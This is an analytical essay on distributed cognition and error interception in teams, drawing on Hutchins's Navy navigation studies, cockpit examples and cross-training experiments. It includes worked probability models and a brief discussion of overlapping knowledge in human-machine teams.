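# Distributed cognition in human-machine teams: does overlapping knowledge reduce serious errors?

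## Distributed cognition and the case for overlapping knowledge

Distributed cognition is the view that people and their tools can do some thinking together as one system, and that researchers should study that system rather than any one member's mind. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist, came to this view in the 1980s while watching teams navigate US Navy ships. He noticed that team members knew a good deal about each other's jobs, and he credited this overlapping knowledge with keeping the teams reliable even though their members made many mistakes. This leaves open whether the overlap prevents the mistakes that would wreck a ship, and the newer question of whether it survives when machines take over some of the jobs.

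### How a ship's team fixes its position

On the open sea, one sailor can usually navigate alone. Near a port, where there is little room to manoeuvre, the work can exceed what one person can compute, so a team takes over. Seifert and Hutchins describe this change in *Learning from Error*, drawing on their time aboard several ships. In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of Hutchins's main book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) trace the work of one such team of up to ten people on an amphibious helicopter carrier in San Diego harbour. Hutchins gives the ship the pseudonym USS Palau.

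The team has to work out where the ship is, usually every three minutes. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the bridge. At a signal over the intercom, they sight three landmarks that the team has already picked. They use an alidade, a sight that shows the landmark together with a scale driven by the ship's gyrocompass. Each bearing taker reads the landmark's direction in degrees off the scale and reports it over the intercom. The recorder logs the numbers and repeats them aloud. The plotter then draws a line through each landmark on the chart at the reported angle, and the ship must be somewhere on each line.

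The plotter does this with a hoey, a one-armed protractor whose markings replace part of the arithmetic. According to *Hoey Position Plotter*, an early description of the instrument, they let the user set the arm to any bearing without any calculation.

Two lines that cross are enough to give a position. The plotter always draws three, and because no reading is perfect they enclose a small triangle instead of meeting in a point. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle grows. Another sailor meanwhile records the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the visual fix with radar and other readings. The supervisors, who are the navigator and an assistant, interpret the chart and the log and give orders to the helmsman. Then the cycle starts again. (A contributor to a sailors' forum thread, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, who saw this done on Navy bridges from 1972 to 1987, adds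 that a second team elsewhere in the ship plotted the position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in poor visibility.)

Taking fixes three minutes apart makes a ship's speed easy to work out without a calculator. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a chapter that Hutchins published in 1990, explains that dividing the yards covered since the last fix by 100 gives the approximate speed in knots. A ship that has moved 1,000 yards is making about ten knots.

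The ship's position came from the whole arrangement rather than from any one person. The bearing taker produced three digits and may have given no thought to what they meant on the chart. The plotter worked from numbers that somebody else had read. The navigator had the broadest view but still worked mainly from what others had written down. Keller and Bazerman stress that nobody on the team is aware of everything at any one moment.

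### What the theory claims

Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, generalised from cases like this one and offered the theory as a foundation for studying how people interact with computers. They base it on two principles. The first is that a thinking system includes whatever elements work together in the process, so the unit can be a ship's bridge or an airline cockpit, and a process is not cognitive merely because it happens in a brain. The second is that the mechanisms of thought include handling objects and passing information between people, as well as handling symbols inside a head. A cockpit's memory, for example, includes what the pilots remember, what they have set on the instruments and what they say to each other.

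In distributed cognition, thinking can spread across the members of a group, between a person and the materials at hand, and over time, because the product of earlier work, such as a printed chart, changes what later work involves. Hollan and his co-authors insist that this is a perspective on all cognition, not a special kind that occurs only in teams.

Distributed cognition matters for the study of errors because it implies that a team's reliability cannot be inferred from that of its members. A reader can accept this while doubting that a ship's bridge literally thinks. Hutchins (1995) argues in *Cognition in the Wild* that a group's cognitive properties depend on how it organises its work and cannot be predicted from knowledge of the individuals. He also says that two heads are not always better than one, and he concluded from computer simulations of communicating groups that more communication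 is not always better. The theory therefore does not guarantee that a team will catch its members' mistakes, but it gives us reason to check who knows what, and who can see what, before expecting it to.

### Three ways to divide what a team knows

A hypothetical team has six members whose jobs form a chain, each handing its result to the next, and each job takes one month to learn. Training the team takes six person-months if members learn only their own jobs and 36 if everyone learns every job. Partial overlap falls in between. If each member also learns the job just before their own, training takes 11 person-months (the first member has no earlier job to learn). If each member also learns all the earlier jobs, it takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6, or 21.

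In the team without overlap, if one member drops out, the chain stops until a replacement arrives. If a member passes on a wrong result, it goes through unless it conflicts with something the next person already has. A plotter who had never used an alidade could still see that the triangle was too large, but would have little idea what kind of misreading had produced it.

When knowledge partly overlaps, someone further down the chain can fill an empty post, although their own work suffers. When a reading goes wrong, someone further down also has experience taking that kind of reading, so they have a fair chance of guessing what happened.

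If every team member knows everything, anyone can replace anyone else and could in principle check anyone else's work. But the team must train everyone in every job and keep that training fresh. Complete overlap can also make some errors harder to catch. Seifert and Hutchins observe that people in different jobs attend to different aspects of the same number, and so notice different errors. A bearing taker who thinks about where the ship ought to be could reject absurd readings, but the same knowledge may influence what the bearing taker sees in the sight. For example, a bearing taker who expects 135 may read 135. Seifert and Hutchins treat this as a trade-off in which no amount of overlap is best in every situation.

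Real navigation teams look most like the 21-month version. Sailors begin with the simplest jobs, which gather data, and move up to the jobs that process it, so a career follows the same path as the information. By the time a sailor plots, he has already taken bearings. Seifert and Hutchins call this alignment especially favourable for finding errors and see no sign that anyone intended it. The overlap is also less of a burden than the arithmetic suggests, because the future plotter does useful work while learning the earlier job. Seifert and Hutchins still list redundant training among the drawbacks, and say they know of no way to quantify the trade-offs.

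This overlap runs mostly in one direction. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short account based on Hutchins's fieldwork, describes how senior staff can supervise, advise and take over from those below them. A new bearing taker has no comparable knowledge of the plotter's work, let alone the navigator's. Mistakes made by the most senior staff are therefore probably the least likely to be caught by others, and it is not obvious that those mistakes matter least.

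### Hutchins's claim that overlap makes the team robust

In the 1990 chapter, as AcaWiki quotes it, Hutchins says that the distribution of knowledge among the navigators makes the system "very robust in the face of individual component failure", where the components include people. His reason is that members have worked through each other's positions, can see much of each other's work, and can step in.

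The main evidence comes from Seifert and Hutchins's observations on the ships. Error rates were surprisingly high, but team members detected and corrected virtually all of the errors before they reached the final output. This is good evidence that such checking happens in real work, since Seifert and Hutchins watched actual operations and recorded many of them on audio and video. It is weaker evidence that overlapping knowledge explains the corrections, because they had no comparable team without overlap and the teams had other protections, including the third line on the chart and supervisors whose job was to look for trouble.

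Local adaptation, as well as overlapping knowledge, kept the work going when something broke. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) analyses how a group responded to a sudden, unexpected change in its work. Hutchins argues that a new division of mental labour emerged as individuals adjusted to their local circumstances, and that the group had found the solution before any participant understood it. This sort of robustness does not depend on a colleague who already knows the answer.

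As worded, the claim also covers only the failure of an individual component while the rest are sound. If the plotter would have misread the landmark in the same way as the bearing taker, the plotter's experience at the alidade is no protection, and the argument for overlap does not apply.

### Shared mental models and transactive memory

Overlapping knowledge is easy to confuse with what team researchers call a shared mental model, which is a similar understanding among team members of the task, the equipment and each other's roles. A shared mental model lets a recorder anticipate when the plotter will need the next number, even if the recorder cannot plot.

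Transactive memory is a division of knowledge in which team members specialise and know who knows what. The results in *Knowledge utilization, coordination, and team performance* suggest that using specialised knowledge and having processes to coordinate it each added more to a team's performance when the other was present. The Psychologist, reporting on a simulated business task, adds that knowing who knows what matters most when a team has split its knowledge by speciality.

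Stanton and colleagues argue in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* that the members of a system have different purposes, so their pictures of the situation can differ and still be compatible, and designers should not always want them to share one. This is a fair objection to everyone knowing everything, but a weaker one to partial overlap, where the plotter keeps a plotter's view but knows enough about bearings to notice an odd one. Knowing whom to ask helps someone who already has a doubt, and the case for overlap is that it produces the doubt. How much overlap that takes is a question for experiments on cross-training, the training of team members in one another's jobs.

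### Why catching most errors is not enough

A serious error is one that would cause grave harm if nobody stopped it, whether or not somebody does. The definition includes intercepted errors, meaning those detected and corrected before they do harm, because otherwise no team could get credit for stopping a serious error.

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins explains that pilots call an item a "killer" if missing it can cause a fatal accident. His example is setting the approach speeds on an MD-80 airliner. As the aircraft slows to land, the pilots must extend panels on the wings at the right speeds, or risk a stall close to the ground. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew opens a booklet at the card for that weight, posts it where both pilots can see it, and sets small markers on both airspeed dials to match. Because both pilots have the same training and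 can see the same card, each can check the other. In more than 100 flights as an observer, Hutchins never saw a crew fail to compute and set these speeds.

The crew could still mark the wrong speeds in two ways. One pilot might set a marker in the wrong place. The landing checklist should catch this, because each pilot compares his or her own dial with the other's and with the card. Or the crew might open the booklet at the card for a much lighter aircraft. Every speed would then be too low, but the same comparison would reveal nothing wrong, because all the markers would match each other and the card. A pilot could discover the mistake by comparing the weight on the card with the weight on the fuel panel a few inches above it, but only if someone thinks to make that separate check.

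A single interception rate does not show this kind of difference. In a hypothetical example, two teams each make 1,000 errors, of which 20 are serious.

| | Errors made | Team A intercepts | Team B intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 980 | 970 | 900 |
| Serious errors | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| All errors | 1,000 | 975 (97.5%) | 918 (91.8%) |

Team A has the better overall rate but lets 15 serious errors through, while Team B lets through only two. This can happen because the overall rate is an average weighted by how common each kind of error is. If *s* is the share of errors that are serious, and a team intercepts a fraction *g* of serious errors and *m* of minor ones, its overall rate is (1 − *s*)*m* + *sg*. With *s* at 2%, a team that caught every minor error and no serious ones would still score 98%.

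The finding that navigation teams caught virtually all of their errors is therefore compatible with almost any record on serious ones. *Learning from Error* contains no error counts and does not sort errors by severity. All the teams in it functioned satisfactorily, which is somewhat reassuring, but if serious errors are rare, a handful of ships would not produce many. Teams could also be better at catching serious errors than trivial ones, since crews have every reason to check the most dangerous items most carefully.

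### Partial knowledge in a machine

Every team described so far included equipment, but an alidade contains no knowledge of plotting. An AI system that takes over or monitors one job might also have some knowledge of the jobs around it. In a human-machine team, where people and automated or AI systems do work that depends on each other, a designer could try to build in overlapping knowledge deliberately instead of relying on people to gain it over their careers.

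A redesign may lose some of the old overlap. Hazlehurst, who studied the three-person crew of the Boeing 727, found that the flight engineer's role helped make the cockpit robust in ways that were not obvious beforehand, and complains that people who redesign cockpits seldom understand what crew performance depends on, before or after the change. Some of what navigators know may also not be in any manual. Hollan and colleagues mention that experienced navigators feel a bearing as a direction relative to their own body, and that this seemed to help them catch some errors. Hutchins, in *Robust Embodied Navigation*, later took up the hypothesis that the team's ability to adapt came partly from how navigators use their bodies. If that is right, a system given everything written about taking bearings could still lack part of what a former bearing taker knows when working at the chart table.

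Human colleagues also bring a sense of responsibility to the work, as well as knowledge. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that each team member seemed to take responsibility for every part of the process to which he could contribute, not just his own post. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to help coordinate joint work, and argues that the parties must also be able to predict one another. A plotter who noticed an absurd bearing and plotted it anyway would have let the others down, and they would know it. It is much less clear what a team may expect of a machine that had the knowledge to flag the error but didn't. For mixed teams, the questions are whether a machine can have this partial knowledge of a colleague's job and whether anyone can hold the machine responsible for using it.

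## How a colleague catches an error, step by step

Seifert and Hutchins list four conditions for detecting an error. To catch a colleague's mistake, a sailor must have access to the error or some sign of it, know enough to expect something different, be paying attention, and be looking at the work from a perspective in which the error shows. Someone may then have to work out the cause, and someone has to correct the error. A team can fail at any of these steps, even if everyone on it could do everyone else's job.

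### The four conditions on a ship's bridge

**Access.** Each team member can see or overhear only part of the team's work, which Hutchins calls the member's horizon of observation. The recorder widens this horizon by repeating every bearing aloud. If a bearing taker reports 253 and the recorder says 235, anyone who heard both numbers can object, which they couldn't do if the recorder wrote the number down silently. Seifert and Hutchins conclude that a team can detect more errors the more openly it works, but that open work is also more distracting. Intercom time is also limited. Bazerman mentions in his review of Hutchins's book that a bearing taker has to report promptly without talking over other people's messages.

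The colleague also needs access in time to correct the error. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a review of how complex systems fail, uses the term "recovery interval" for the period after a mistake in which people can still reverse it before it does harm. If a plotter on a ship making ten knots notices a bad fix only when the next one disagrees with it, the ship has already travelled about 1,000 yards. That is early enough in open water but may not be in a narrow channel.

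**Knowledge or expectation.** In the 1988 report, the person who detects an error needs either knowledge of the process or some expectation about its correct outcome. In their 1989 conference paper, Seifert and Hutchins mention only knowledge of the outcome. A navigator who has never taken a bearing with an alidade can still reject a fix that puts the ship on dry land, or see that something is wrong when the chart shows deep water at the plotted position but the depth reading is shallow.

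A colleague can therefore catch an error without overlapping knowledge, but having it probably gives them more precise expectations. Someone who has taken bearings knows which readings are hard to get right and which mistakes are common, so they may doubt a number that looks plausible on the chart.

How much a colleague has to know to catch a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. The Navigator's *Error Management* (2016), an article for ships' officers, distinguishes unintentional slips and lapses from errors caused by misapplied knowledge or ignored rules. An equally trained colleague can catch a slip such as two swapped digits, because the person who made it would recognise it too. If the person has misunderstood the task, an equally trained colleague may share the misunderstanding, so the team needs someone who understands the task better.

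**Attention.** Most members of a navigation team check each other with whatever attention their own jobs leave over. Seifert and Hutchins point out that a high workload may therefore both cause more errors, through stress, and leave people less able to catch them. As an invented example, a team that makes 20 errors in a quiet hour and catches 90% of them lets two affect the ship's course. If the team makes 40 errors in a busy hour and catches only 75%, ten get through, five times as many. Busy hours are also likely to be those near land, where the ship has the least room for error.

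**Perspective.** Bearing takers often work like "meter readers", as Seifert and Hutchins put it. They know what the number is for, but their job doesn't require them to think of it as a direction, so they often pass on errors they could have recognised. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction before he can draw anything, so a wildly wrong bearing becomes a line across the wrong part of the harbour.

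The bearing taker's gyrocompass display showed only part of the scale. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that a display of the full 360 degrees would remind him that the number is a direction, and he might then catch more of his own mistakes. They don't recommend it outright, because he might read the bearing he expected rather than the one shown. He would also be looking at the number in much the same way as the plotter, so the team would lose some of the difference in perspective that had helped it find errors.

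There is also some evidence from outside navigation that a different perspective helps. Woods and colleagues report a synthesis of studies of simulated and real emergencies at nuclear power plants. When operators had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view. This is encouraging because errors in a nuclear emergency can be very serious. However, we cannot infer much from it about how far crew members' jobs should overlap, because the people who corrected the errors could have succeeded either because they presumably knew a good deal about the plant or because they had not committed themselves to the mistaken explanation.

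### Why the plotter draws a third line

The plotter needs only two bearings to get a position, but any two lines cross unless they are parallel. If one bearing is wrong, the lines still meet at a point, and the plotter can't tell from the drawing that the point is wrong.

The third line lets him check the bearings against each other. If all three bearings were perfect, the third line would pass through the point where the first two cross. If it misses by a lot, at least one bearing is wrong. A position on a chart has two unknowns, north–south and east–west, and each bearing supplies one equation. Two equations are just enough to solve for both unknowns, so they can't contradict each other, but a third equation can contradict their solution.

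If a landmark is at distance *d* and its bearing is wrong by an angle *e*, the line passes the ship's true position at a distance of *d* × sin *e*. For a landmark two nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves the line by about 70 yards, and an error of ten degrees moves it by about 700. The check is therefore best at finding errors that move the line a long way. This is useful, but a larger shift is not always more serious. A shift of 70 yards could put a ship aground in a narrow channel, while one of 700 might not matter in open sea.

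There is something else that the triangle doesn't show, which is the line at fault. Moving any one of the three could make it close. To find the bad bearing, the plotter has to bring in something more, such as a repeated sighting, the position that he expected from the last fix, a depth reading, or his own experience of how bearings go wrong. If he tries swapping two digits in one of the numbers and the lines suddenly meet, he has a good guess at what happened. This is where having done the bearing taker's job starts to help. (A third line also works best when only one bearing is bad. Errors with a common cause are a harder problem.)

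The bearing taker is unlikely to see any of this, because he is outside, away from the chart, and may have taken only one or two of the three bearings. The plotter has all three, and his job is to combine them. Drawing the fix necessarily involves checking his colleague's work, so he doesn't have to make a separate decision to check it.

But the plotter would get much the same protection if he had never taken a bearing, or if he had no colleagues. According to *The American Practical Navigator*, a navigator on a civilian ship often has to both take the bearings and plot them, because the ship has fewer people available than a naval vessel. A navigator working alone who takes three bearings gets the same triangle as a Navy team. The plotting method would therefore have exposed some of the errors that the Navy teams caught even if the sailors had known nothing about each other's jobs.

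### Promotion along the path of the data

The central observation in *Learning from Error* is that sailors move through jobs in the same order as the data, so the person who receives a faulty number has usually done the work that produced it. That person therefore meets two of the four conditions, access and knowledge.

The people who see an error can easily be different from the people who know enough to recognise it. A company might have technicians take measurements and analysts hired straight from university interpret them. Every bad measurement would reach an analyst, but no analyst would ever have held the instrument. Similarly, if the Navy moved a ship's experienced bearing takers to the engine room, the ship would still have plenty of people who understood bearings, but none of them would be in a position to see one. Both organisations would have the knowledge they need to catch the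 error, but would catch fewer errors than they could.

Seifert and Hutchins say that cooperative systems can work without this alignment. Nobody seems to have planned it on the ships, so a designer working from a list of official duties would not find it there. If the Navy recruited plotters directly, or gave the bearing taker's job to a machine, the alignment would be lost even though every job on the list could still be done competently.

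The University of St Andrews' *Pattern 10*, one of a set of recurring patterns drawn from fieldwork, describes the same arrangement on a naval bridge and in an ambulance control room, where staff also work in the junior roles before they coordinate and supervise. It says designers may have good reason to adopt the arrangement, especially for small teams doing closely linked, safety-critical work. It also suggests shared electronic records and audio or video links, which would let a supervisor elsewhere see the circumstances in which a colleague is working. These would be less useful to a supervisor who had never done the colleague's job. The two settings show that the arrangement recurs, but the comparison did not measure whether teams organised this way have fewer accidents.

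### Finding the cause and putting it right

A team can often correct an error without diagnosing it. When the triangle is too large, the plotter can ask for the bearings again, and if the new lines meet, the team continues. The team still doesn't know why the first reading was bad, so the error may happen again at the next fix. With three minutes between fixes, repeating the bearings may still be the sensible choice.

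Seifert and Hutchins give one example in which an observer did more. A ship was directly west of a harbour entrance at noon, and somebody asked a novice navigator how far west it should go to be back in harbour at 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour entrance, which gave him a point far to the west of the ship. A more experienced quartermaster (a sailor who specialises in navigation) was watching, and objected that the ship could not keep heading west all the way to that point and still be back on time.

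The novice had found the place from which the ship would need four hours to get home. But the ship had only four hours in total, and would use some of them reaching that place. If the ship needs *h* hours to return from its present position, it has 4 − *h* hours to spare and should continue west for half of them, or (4 − *h*)/2 hours.

Suppose the ship is making ten knots and is ten miles from the harbour, so that *h* is one. It should go west for an hour and a half, turn around 25 miles out at 1330, and spend two and a half hours coming back. The novice's turning point would be 40 miles out, so the ship would reach it at 1500 and get home at 1900, three hours late.

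This is better evidence for overlapping knowledge than any bad bearing, because there was no triangle to reveal the mistake. The novice had used his instruments properly and got a clear answer, and it took somebody who could do the calculation to see that he had answered the wrong question. Seifert and Hutchins think the quartermaster was reconstructing the novice's reasoning, which is plausible, though the quartermaster's remark shows only that he knew the answer could not be right. They suggest that the novice had started from a more familiar problem, the distance to a known place. A colleague who recognises that can explain the difference between the two problems, which is more useful than telling him to try again.

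Corrections on the ships were sometimes much less helpful. Seifert and Hutchins heard some that amounted to a complaint or an instruction to do better. They suggest that the person who found the error may have been unable to offer more, because he had his own job to do and lacked the time or a suitable channel to teach. One alternative is an apprenticeship, in which two people do the work of one and the expert is free to teach. A navigation team gives each person a separate job and relies on shared knowledge to catch some errors, which requires less labour but leaves less opportunity for explanation.

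The quality of the correction affects later errors as well as the present one. A novice who repeats a mistake without useful feedback makes it a habit. Other members of the team may also learn from overhearing a good correction, including people who will later have to catch the same mistake in somebody else. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 6*, a reading guide to the chapter in which Hutchins returned to the four conditions, includes the question of why some errors might be better than none. Errors can be useful because they show what a novice has yet to learn and give the rest of the team practice in detection. This argument applies only to errors that the team intercepts, so it depends on the team catching serious ones before they cause harm, such as running a ship aground.

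### The evaluator, who watches but does not compute

Some of the ships had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who took no part in the calculations. He watched how the others worked and judged whether the result was good. Monitoring was his only job, while the others had to fit it in around their own tasks. Seifert and Hutchins see the same strategy in the roles of a ship's captain and the senior captain in an airline cockpit.

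The evaluator also checks whether the result fits the physical world, which Seifert and Hutchins say nothing else in the system would do reliably. This check helps catch errors that leave all the figures consistent with each other, as when the airliner's speed markers matched each other and the wrong card. A colleague who only compares the figures will miss such an error, but one who looks out of the window might notice it.

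An evaluator who stays out of the calculations leaves the team with one fewer skilled worker, and he may find an error much later than someone checking each step as it was done. Whether the role is worthwhile depends partly on how many errors remain after checking. If an evaluator who joined in the calculations reduced the team's errors from 100 to 80, and the team then caught 85% of them, 12 would get through. If he stayed out and the team made all 100 errors, it would have to catch more than 88 to do better. These numbers are invented, and Seifert and Hutchins give none, but they show why a higher error rate is not in itself an argument against having an evaluator. It also matters when he notices an error, because a correction is less useful after the ship has turned.

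### How far the ship observations support the claim

Seifert and Hutchins found that sailors corrected "virtually all" of their errors. They took notes throughout, made extensive audio recordings on two ships, and recorded sound and video on another. Hutchins also had many years' experience of ocean navigation, which would have helped him recognise mistakes. These are strengths, and a laboratory study of students would have lacked the pressure of the sailors' work and their careers in it.

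Without error counts, though, we cannot turn "virtually all" into a percentage or tell whether it held on every ship. The omission is understandable because the project studied how novices learn. Hutchins, in *Navigating US Navy Ships*, lists its 1992 journal article under the title *Error as Opportunity*. A detailed description of a correction is more useful than a count for studying learning, but a claim about safety needs the count.

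A complete count of errors would have been hard to produce, because an observer on the bridge, like a colleague, can notice an error only if there is something to see or hear. If a bearing taker misread the scale by half a degree and nobody reacted, the recording might contain nothing unusual. Errors that somebody corrected out loud are the easiest to find on a tape, so the observed share of errors that were corrected is probably somewhat too high.

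Accident records have the opposite problem. Woods and colleagues repeat the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's point that incident reports contain the errors people failed to detect and reverse in time. An investigator who read only those reports would conclude that colleagues hardly ever catch errors. To estimate an interception rate, researchers need both the caught and the uncaught errors from the same teams over the same period, with some measure of how much harm each could have done. Seifert and Hutchins make a strong case for how overlap helps, but they have neither such data nor a comparison team whose members knew only their own jobs, so the size of the benefit remains unknown.

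### Detection as a chain of probabilities

One way to see what overlap can contribute is to treat interception as a chain in which every link has to hold. For a given error and a given colleague, the chance of interception is:

P(caught) = P(visible) × P(understood, if visible) × P(attended to, if visible and understood) × P(voiced and acted on, if all of these hold)

"Understood" here means the colleague knows enough to recognise the error if he looks at it. The formula expresses Seifert and Hutchins's account in numbers, though they do not use it themselves. It combines their conditions for detection with the need for somebody to speak up and correct the error. Perspective has no link of its own because it affects two others, what a colleague can recognise and what he pays attention to.

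Suppose an error is visible to a colleague 90% of the time, he would understand it in 80% of those cases, he is paying attention in 60% of the cases that remain, and he speaks up and gets it corrected in 90% of those. About 39% of errors are then corrected (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.389), and the other 61% get through, even though each step succeeds at least 60% of the time.

| Link | Starting value | Errors caught if the link improves by 0.1 | Errors caught if the link is perfect |
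|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.9 | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Understood | 0.8 | 43.7% | 48.6% |
| Attended to | 0.6 | 45.4% | 64.8% |
| Voiced and acted on | 0.9 | 43.2% | 43.2% |

If all the links are equally hard to improve, the weakest is the one most worth improving, which in this example is attention. If the colleague were trained to understand every error, the team would still catch fewer than half of them, but with full attention and no extra training it would catch nearly 65%. With the third line on the chart, bad bearings get close to full attention, because the plotter has to attend to them to draw the fix.

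Overlapping knowledge still matters. If the colleague knew much less about the job and would understand only 40% of the errors he could see, the team would catch about 19% of errors. Raising his understanding to 80% would double that share. More overlap helps most when a team has very little of it, and helps less when someone could already recognise the error but is too busy to look.

The links also affect one another. Suppose the team puts everybody on one open intercom, which makes every error visible, but the extra chatter reduces attention from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance of interception falls to 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%. Training could improve two links together, if knowing a colleague's job also tells a sailor when to look. Without the intercom, raising understanding from 0.8 to 0.9 and attention from 0.6 to 0.7 would increase the chance of interception to 51%.

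More colleagues also help. If each had the same 39% chance of catching an error and their lapses were independent, two would catch about 63% of errors and eight would catch about 98%. But on a team of ten at most, eight people are unlikely to have checked every bearing. So if the claim that "virtually all" errors were caught is even roughly right, either the steps must have been much more likely to succeed on those ships than in this example, or the triangle and the other built-in checks must have exposed many of the errors.

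The chain also has to be worked out separately for different kinds of error. The 39% might describe a plotter checking a bearing taker. Suppose instead that the navigator makes a serious mistake in front of a junior sailor. The sailor can see as much as the plotter and is as attentive, but he would understand the mistake only 30% of the time and would get it corrected in half the cases where he noticed it. The chance of interception is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 8%. Both figures could be true of the same team, and if bearing errors were much more common, the team's overall interception rate would stay close to 39%.

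## How much of a colleague's job it helps to know

Experiments on cross-training provide the comparison that the ship observations lacked. Researchers teach members of some teams their teammates' jobs, teach members of other teams only their own, and then give every team the same task. This is a much better way to test whether overlapping knowledge has any effect. However, these experiments mostly measure teamwork and task performance, so they provide only indirect evidence about serious errors.

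### What cross-training did for teams in the laboratory

Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996), in *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to cross-training or no cross-training, and to a high or low workload. Cross-training had an important effect on the students' teamwork, communication and performance. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that this effect would depend on workload.

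None of these outcomes measures the share of mistakes that teammates caught. A cross-trained team might score higher because its members caught more of each other's mistakes, made fewer mistakes, or spent less time asking each other for information. Hutchins's argument for overlap depends on the first explanation, which a performance score can't distinguish from the other two.

Two years later, some of the same researchers ran another study, *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998), in which 40 three-person teams performed a simulated radar task. The cross-trained teams learned more about each other's jobs, as intended, but cross-training mattered only when the workload was high. That is plausible, because an operator who doesn't know what a colleague needs can ask when things are quiet but may have no time to ask when they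 are busy. However, the finding conflicts with the 1996 result.

Cannon-Bowers and colleagues suggest that cross-training may let teams coordinate without having to talk. This is good for performance, but it could make errors harder to intercept, because talking was part of what exposed them on the ships. A recorder who knows exactly when the plotter wants each number might see no need to repeat it aloud, and the team would then work faster but lose a check. In the chain of probabilities, overlap would have made team members less likely to see an error, though more likely to understand one they did see.

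### Better teamwork without more backup

In *The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness*, Marks, Sabella and colleagues (2002) investigated how cross-training helps. They ran two computer-simulation experiments, one with 45 teams and one with 49. In both, cross-training gave team members a more similar understanding of how they were supposed to work together. This shared understanding was linked to performance through coordination, which roughly means having the right people do the right things at the right time.

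In *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, Sabella (2000) measured backup behaviour as well as coordination. Backup behaviour is team researchers' term for one member stepping in to help or correct another, so it is closer than coordination to catching mistakes. Sabella put 135 psychology students into teams of three, which flew missions on a PC helicopter simulator. This dissertation probably describes the first of the two experiments described above, since it also has 45 teams.

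Cross-training made team members' mental models of the team more accurate and more similar. Teams whose members backed each other up more often and more effectively also performed better. But neither the accuracy nor the similarity of their mental models predicted how often or how well they did so.

This result counts against the case for overlap. If understanding a colleague's role produces the doubt that stops an error, teams with a better understanding should have stepped in more. But the result is limited evidence for two reasons. Sharing a mental model is not the same as being able to do a colleague's job, and an experiment with 45 teams could easily have missed a modest relationship. If the true correlation were 0.2, a standard significance test on that sample would fail to detect it about three times in four.

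Sabella also varied the complexity of the simulated environment and found that it made no difference to the effect of cross-training. Complexity differs from workload, but this result is another reason to be cautious about the finding that cross-training helps only busy teams.

### Hearing about a job, watching it and doing it

Cross-training varies in depth. In positional clarification, a trainer tells team members about each other's jobs. In positional modelling, they also see the jobs done. In positional rotation, they take a turn at doing them. The sailors had a very long version of rotation, because each had actually held the earlier job.

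Experimental results differ on how deep the training has to be. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues found rotation effective for tasks in which members depend heavily on each other. Sabella's results favoured clarification and modelling, which are cheaper. Marks and colleagues report inconsistent results from their two experiments on the depth needed to improve shared mental models.

Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (2000), in *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training*, compared full cross-training with a shorter conceptual course about teamwork. One group of three-person teams received the full training, another took the shorter course, and two served as controls. All the teams then flew two simulated helicopter missions. Full cross-training increased members' interpositional knowledge, meaning their knowledge of the other positions in the team, but there was only weak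 support for the idea that it improved performance. Support for the shorter course was minimal.

The doubtful step, at least in the laboratory, is therefore the one from knowing more to performing better. Sometimes the training doesn't even increase knowledge. Pryor, in *Cross-training in virtual teams*, compared rotation and clarification with training in a member's own role alone, and found no effect on team performance. Pryor suggests that the training may have been too weak, or may have overloaded people with information. But it also had no significant effect on interpositional knowledge, so the experiment is very little evidence about whether overlap would have helped.

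Training time also complicates the comparison. If a three-person team has ten hours to train, members who learn only their own jobs get ten hours of practice each. If they rotate evenly, each gets only three hours and twenty minutes in their own job. When an experiment holds total training time fixed, the cross-trained team therefore gives up practice for overlap, and its members may start the test as relative beginners. If the cross-trained team gets extra hours instead, it may do better simply because it has practised more. Both designs are valid, but they test different things. Both also differ from the ships, where people gained overlapping knowledge through years of useful work.

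Time spent on cross-training could also go to other kinds of team training. Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007), in *Testing Three Team Training Strategies In Intact Teams*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that team training in general had a small-to-moderate positive effect on performance. They compared cross-training with guided self-correction, in which a team learns to review its own work, and with coordination and adaptation training, which teaches members to change how they work together and to manage with less communication. Coordination and adaptation training seemed to be the most useful of the three.

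*Training Adaptive Teams* supports the same conclusion. Some teams had perturbation training, in which disruptions during practice force members to find new ways to coordinate. These teams significantly outperformed the others in two of three critical tests. The cross-trained teams had the highest average in one critical test and gained more shared knowledge of teamwork. Teams that had practised a fixed procedure adapted worst.

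Cross-training is a reasonable way to achieve good performance under changing conditions, though perhaps not the best. These comparisons don't show whether it is the best way to catch errors. It might be, since a team can be very good at adapting to a lost radio link and still have nobody who would recognise a bad bearing.

### What a correlation between team knowledge and performance shows

Far more studies measure what teams know without trying to change it. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies of "team cognition" and estimated its correlation with team performance at about 0.38.

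A correlation of 0.38 is substantial for research on teams. If knowledge and performance both follow a bell curve, about 62% of the teams in the better half for knowledge are also in the better half for performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. But squaring 0.38 gives about 0.14, so differences in team cognition are associated with only about 14% of the variation in performance. A manager who knew two teams' knowledge scores would still often be wrong about which would perform better.

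Team cognition, as DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus use the term, includes both shared mental models and transactive memory, so a high score can reflect either overlapping knowledge or a well-organised division of it. The figure therefore doesn't support overlap in particular.

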